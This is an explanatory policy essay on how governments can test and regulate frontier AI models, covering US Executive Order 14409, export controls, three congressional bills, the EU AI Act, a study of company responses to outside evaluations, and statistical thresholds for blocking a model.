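President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, deals with one danger, AI models' ability to attack computer systems. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA to develop classified benchmarks for this ability, according to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026). The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting other officials, as Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) explains. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they give early access to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

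Developers can decline all of this. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause in the order saying that it doesn't authorise a compulsory licence. The order also gives CAISI no role, despite the centre's experience. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports that only the participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, can see the details of the framework.

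The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider would catch a mistake. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. The government would still make the final decision. This would reduce the risk of error. Officials could compare every participating model on the same classified benchmarks, but buyers, foreign governments and most scientists still wouldn't see the benchmarks or the results.

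### Export controls as a way to block a model

On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company restored them on July 1. Export controls let the department require a licence before a company supplies certain technology to foreigners. A developer with customers worldwide may struggle to exclude every foreigner, so export limits can also cause Americans to lose access to a model.

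The US government can therefore block a model in practice, even though no law requires developers to pass a test. But export controls set no pass mark for AI models. A body with published tests and thresholds would give developers more warning and give courts a standard to check decisions against.

The government has also asked for outside scrutiny through a voluntary accord that six AI companies signed in September. In December the companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*), so a company that missed a deadline would not be breaking the law.

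### Three bills in Congress

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals as they stood on December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in who would do the testing and what a model would need before release:

| Proposal | Who would test or check | What would happen before release | Stage |
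|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards to meet | Revised version of a July bill |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The developer would need approval | Introduced on December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The model would have to meet government safety standards | Discussion draft |

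Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has changed a good deal since July. The July version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), and set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The Foundation for American Innovation describes two outside checks in that version. A licensed organisation would judge whether a developer's safety plan was good enough, and an auditor would certify that the developer followed it. Neither would require a common benchmark. The July version would also have stopped states from passing new laws on outside audits, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, whereas none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

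Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to drug approval. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would test models both before a company used them internally and before it released them. It could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The Act's sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, were still asking experts for comments when they published an outline in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

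The SAFE AI Act would come closest of the three to a like-for-like test, because one government would set the standards and its own staff would test the models. The other two could produce comparable results only if the regulator made every private organisation use the same protocol. But most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, and the best models nearly saturated SWE-bench Pro in less than half that time.

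Illinois has gone further than any other state on outside scrutiny. Its frontier AI law requires independent third-party audits, which IAPP's *A view from DC* calls the main difference from similar laws in California and New York. California's law only requires developers to disclose how far they involved third-party evaluators. An audit of whether a company keeps its promises is useful, but two companies that made different promises can both pass.

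### What the European Union can demand

The EU's AI Act has set rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

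The Commission can first ask a developer for documents. If the documents don't show whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must give access through an API or other technical means, which can include the source code. The Commission can then require the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

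A developer that refuses access can face the same maximum fine as one that breaks the rules, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.

The Commission therefore holds more of the four powers than any American agency, but it doesn't approve models in advance. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. No common protocol yet exists for most systemic risks, so developers still choose much of the method.

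A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply. Developers that sign it agree to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own testers. The main exceptions are when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or when the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. After release, they also agree to give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, and not to retaliate against evaluators for publishing their findings.

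The code provides for much of the access a testing body would need. But the developer chooses its evaluators before release, and two evaluators can use different tests. The AI Office could fix part of this without a new law by publishing a protocol and treating results from tests that follow it as stronger evidence.

### What companies have done with outside findings

Obtaining a model and publishing its score may achieve little if the developer ignores the result. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, looked for public evidence of what companies did after outsiders found a problem.

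The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about frontier models. Of these, 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that could pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety policies. The researchers then checked the 179 that met their criteria for significant risk.

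The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response to 154 of the 179 (86.0%). A response counted only if the company described a particular remedy, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly connected it to the finding. Governments reacted only slightly more often. The researchers documented some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

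These figures measure only public responses, so they don't show that companies left 86% of the problems unfixed. An evaluator may report a fault privately, and the developer may repair it without mentioning the evaluator. A company can also fix several faults at once by releasing a new model. The classification also involves judgement, because people can disagree about what counts as a significant risk or a proportionate remedy. Even if companies had privately dealt with half of the 154 findings, 77 would remain, or 43% of the 179. Readers can't tell whether the real number is higher or lower.

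The Belfer Center recommends formal procedures for responses, repairs and follow-up, like those in food, transport and finance. A testing body could begin by giving developers both the right and the duty to reply to its findings. They might have 30 days to say whether they accept a finding, what they will change and by when. The body could then repeat the test and publish both results. This would be much easier to introduce than a power to block models, and it would fill the gap the study found.

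### How a score becomes a decision

A regulator that can block a model has to set a threshold for which test results justify blocking it. Testers can estimate how often a model breaks into simulated networks, but how much of that risk a country should accept is a political question. The regulator should publish the threshold before it sees the scores, or it will be under pressure to change it for a popular model.

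Wherever it sets the threshold, it will make mistakes of two kinds. A false pass releases a dangerous model, and a false failure holds back a safe one. If P is the probability that a model is dangerous, releasing it costs P × (cost of a false pass) on average, and holding it back costs (1 − P) × (cost of a false failure). Holding it back is cheaper when P is greater than

cost of a false failure / (cost of a false failure + cost of a false pass)

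Suppose a government decides that a model is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards if it can solve at least 50% of a large pool of hacking tasks. It estimates that a false pass would cost society $900 million and a false failure $100 million. It should then hold back any model with more than a 10% chance of reaching the 50% limit, since 100 / (100 + 900) = 10%.

A developer submits a model that solves 94 of 200 tasks, or 47%. This is below the 50% limit, but the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. If all true success rates near the limit seemed equally likely before the test, there is about a 20% chance that the model's true rate is 50% or more. The regulator should not allow the model's release yet. To reduce that chance to 10% with 200 tasks, the model would have to score no more than about 45.5%.

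More testing costs far less than either mistake, so the regulator runs another 600 tasks, of which the model solves 276. It has now solved 370 of 800:

| | First 200 tasks | All 800 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 47% | 46.25% |
| Standard error | 3.5 points | 1.8 points |
| Chance of being over the limit | 20% | 1.7% |
| Average cost of releasing | $180 million | $15 million |
| Average cost of holding back | $80 million | $98 million |
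| Cheaper choice | Hold back | Release |

The score hardly moved, but the decision changed because the measurement became more precise. A regulator can therefore divide scores into three groups: clear passes, clear failures, and results close enough to the threshold to need more tests. It could let trusted partners use a model in the last group during those tests.

The size of the extra test has to be fixed in advance, and every task has to count. Otherwise a developer could keep taking new 200-task tests until its model got a lucky score. A model exactly at the limit would have about a 10% chance of release on each test, so over five tests its chance of release would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

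The standard error in this example covers only chance in which tasks were selected. Suppose a better scaffold and a larger token budget would have added four points to the model's score. Its true rate would then be about 50.25%, and the regulator should hold the model back after all. The extra 600 tasks would have made the regulator more confident in the wrong decision. For a test of dangerous abilities, it makes sense to spend money on elicitation before buying more questions, and to lower the threshold by a margin to allow for whatever the testers may have missed.

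The costs are even harder to estimate than the score. If a false pass cost $9.9 billion instead of $900 million, the acceptable chance of one would fall from 10% to 1%, and the model would have to wait even with 800 tasks completed. Any threshold a regulator sets implies some view of these costs, even if the regulator leaves them out of its calculation.

Developers also weigh the costs differently from society. If lawsuits would cost the developer only $50 million of the $900 million, while a delay would cost it $100 million in sales, it would gain from releasing the model at any risk up to 100 / 150, or 67%. The liability rules in the SAFE AI Act would narrow this difference by making developers pay for more of the harm. The rules would work less well for a disaster that cost more than the developer was worth.

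### Voluntary or compulsory testing

Voluntary agreements have allowed CAISI to carry out dozens of evaluations without any power to demand a model. A company that cooperates willingly may also explain its systems and lend its engineers, while one under compulsion may do only what the law requires.

A voluntary scheme is weakest when a result would embarrass a developer. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other advocacy groups said that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026). They want audits to be compulsory and independent. Compulsory testing would stop developers from skipping the tests they expect to fail.

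A stronger argument for waiting is that the tests aren't ready. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the most important requirements in OpenAI's proposal for federal rules depend on evaluation methods that don't yet exist. If Congress had made SWE-bench Pro a legal requirement when OpenAI recommended the benchmark, developers would have had to run their models on a test with many broken tasks.

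This is a reason to let a technical body choose and replace benchmarks rather than write them into law. But testers need access to models to develop better tests, so it doesn't justify keeping access voluntary. Congress could first make access and publication compulsory. It could then let the body block models only for dangers that testers can measure fairly directly, such as the ability to break into a network, and add other dangers as the methods improve.

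### Models from abroad and models anyone can download

A country can impose conditions on foreign companies that want to sell there. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. A developer can respond by staying out of that market, and a national ban won't stop a criminal who uses the model from another country.

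The four powers are worth very different amounts for an open-weight model that is already online:

| Power | Closed model from a domestic developer | Open-weight model released abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain | Needs an agreement or a law | Not needed, since anyone can download it |
| Publish | Useful to buyers and governments | Useful, and gives defenders a warning |
| Require changes | The developer can update every user's version | Changes don't reach existing copies |
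| Block release | Can work before and after release | Too late, though a country can stop local companies from hosting it |

A testing body should test important open-weight models as soon as they appear, as UK AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3, whether or not the developer cooperates. If an open-weight model is made in its own country, the body would have to finish testing before release, because it couldn't require changes afterwards.

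If similar models will soon be available elsewhere, holding one back only delays the risk. If the eight-month gap that CAISI estimated for DeepSeek V4 Pro also held for hacking, blocking a dangerous American model would give defenders roughly that long to repair their software before an open-weight model had the same ability. That could be well worth the delay, but only if the body shared its findings with the people making the repairs. If the gap were only two months, a long delay would have nearly the same drawbacks but protect people for much less time.

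### How countries could accept one another's results

If ten countries each required their own 30-day test, one after another, the tests would delay a model's release by 300 days. Running them at the same time would shorten the delay, but ten governments would still pay for the same work, and ten sets of testers would need access to an unreleased model.

Countries have solved this problem for chemicals. In 1981 the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, set up a system in which members accept safety data from one another's laboratories if the laboratories follow agreed test methods and quality rules. Each government still decides for itself whether to allow the chemical.

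The same division would suit AI, since governments are more likely to agree on how to measure a danger than on how much of it to accept. Suppose a British institute finds that a model solves 47% of an agreed set of hacking tasks. A country with a limit of 50% and little concern about measurement error could allow the model, while one with a limit of 45% could refuse it. Both could use the British result while keeping their own limits.

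For this to work, countries would have to agree on the tasks, scaffold, token budget and grader. Each institute would have to show that it gets the same scores as the others on the same open-weight models. The Network's 2024 exercise suggests that matching scores would take practice. The institute that tested a model would also have to share its full records and identify the exact version it tested, so that a developer couldn't get one version approved in London and sell another in Tokyo.

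If countries relied on each other's test results, one assessor's error could spread to other countries, as it could when Australia relies on foreign certificates for medical devices. A second institute could repeat a random tenth of the tests to catch such errors. Countries might also need to add local tests, for example of whether a model's safeguards work in their languages.

Secrecy would be a harder problem, because other countries can't rely on the benchmarks under Executive Order 14409 while the United States keeps them classified. The United States could share some of them with close allies through intelligence channels, but most countries would have to trust the American results without seeing the tests. An international system would need a common set of tests that every participating institute could inspect, and countries could add their own classified tests. China's participation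 would add a great deal, because Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models. Chinese and American institutes could start by comparing their scores on models that are already public, without either side handing over anything secret.
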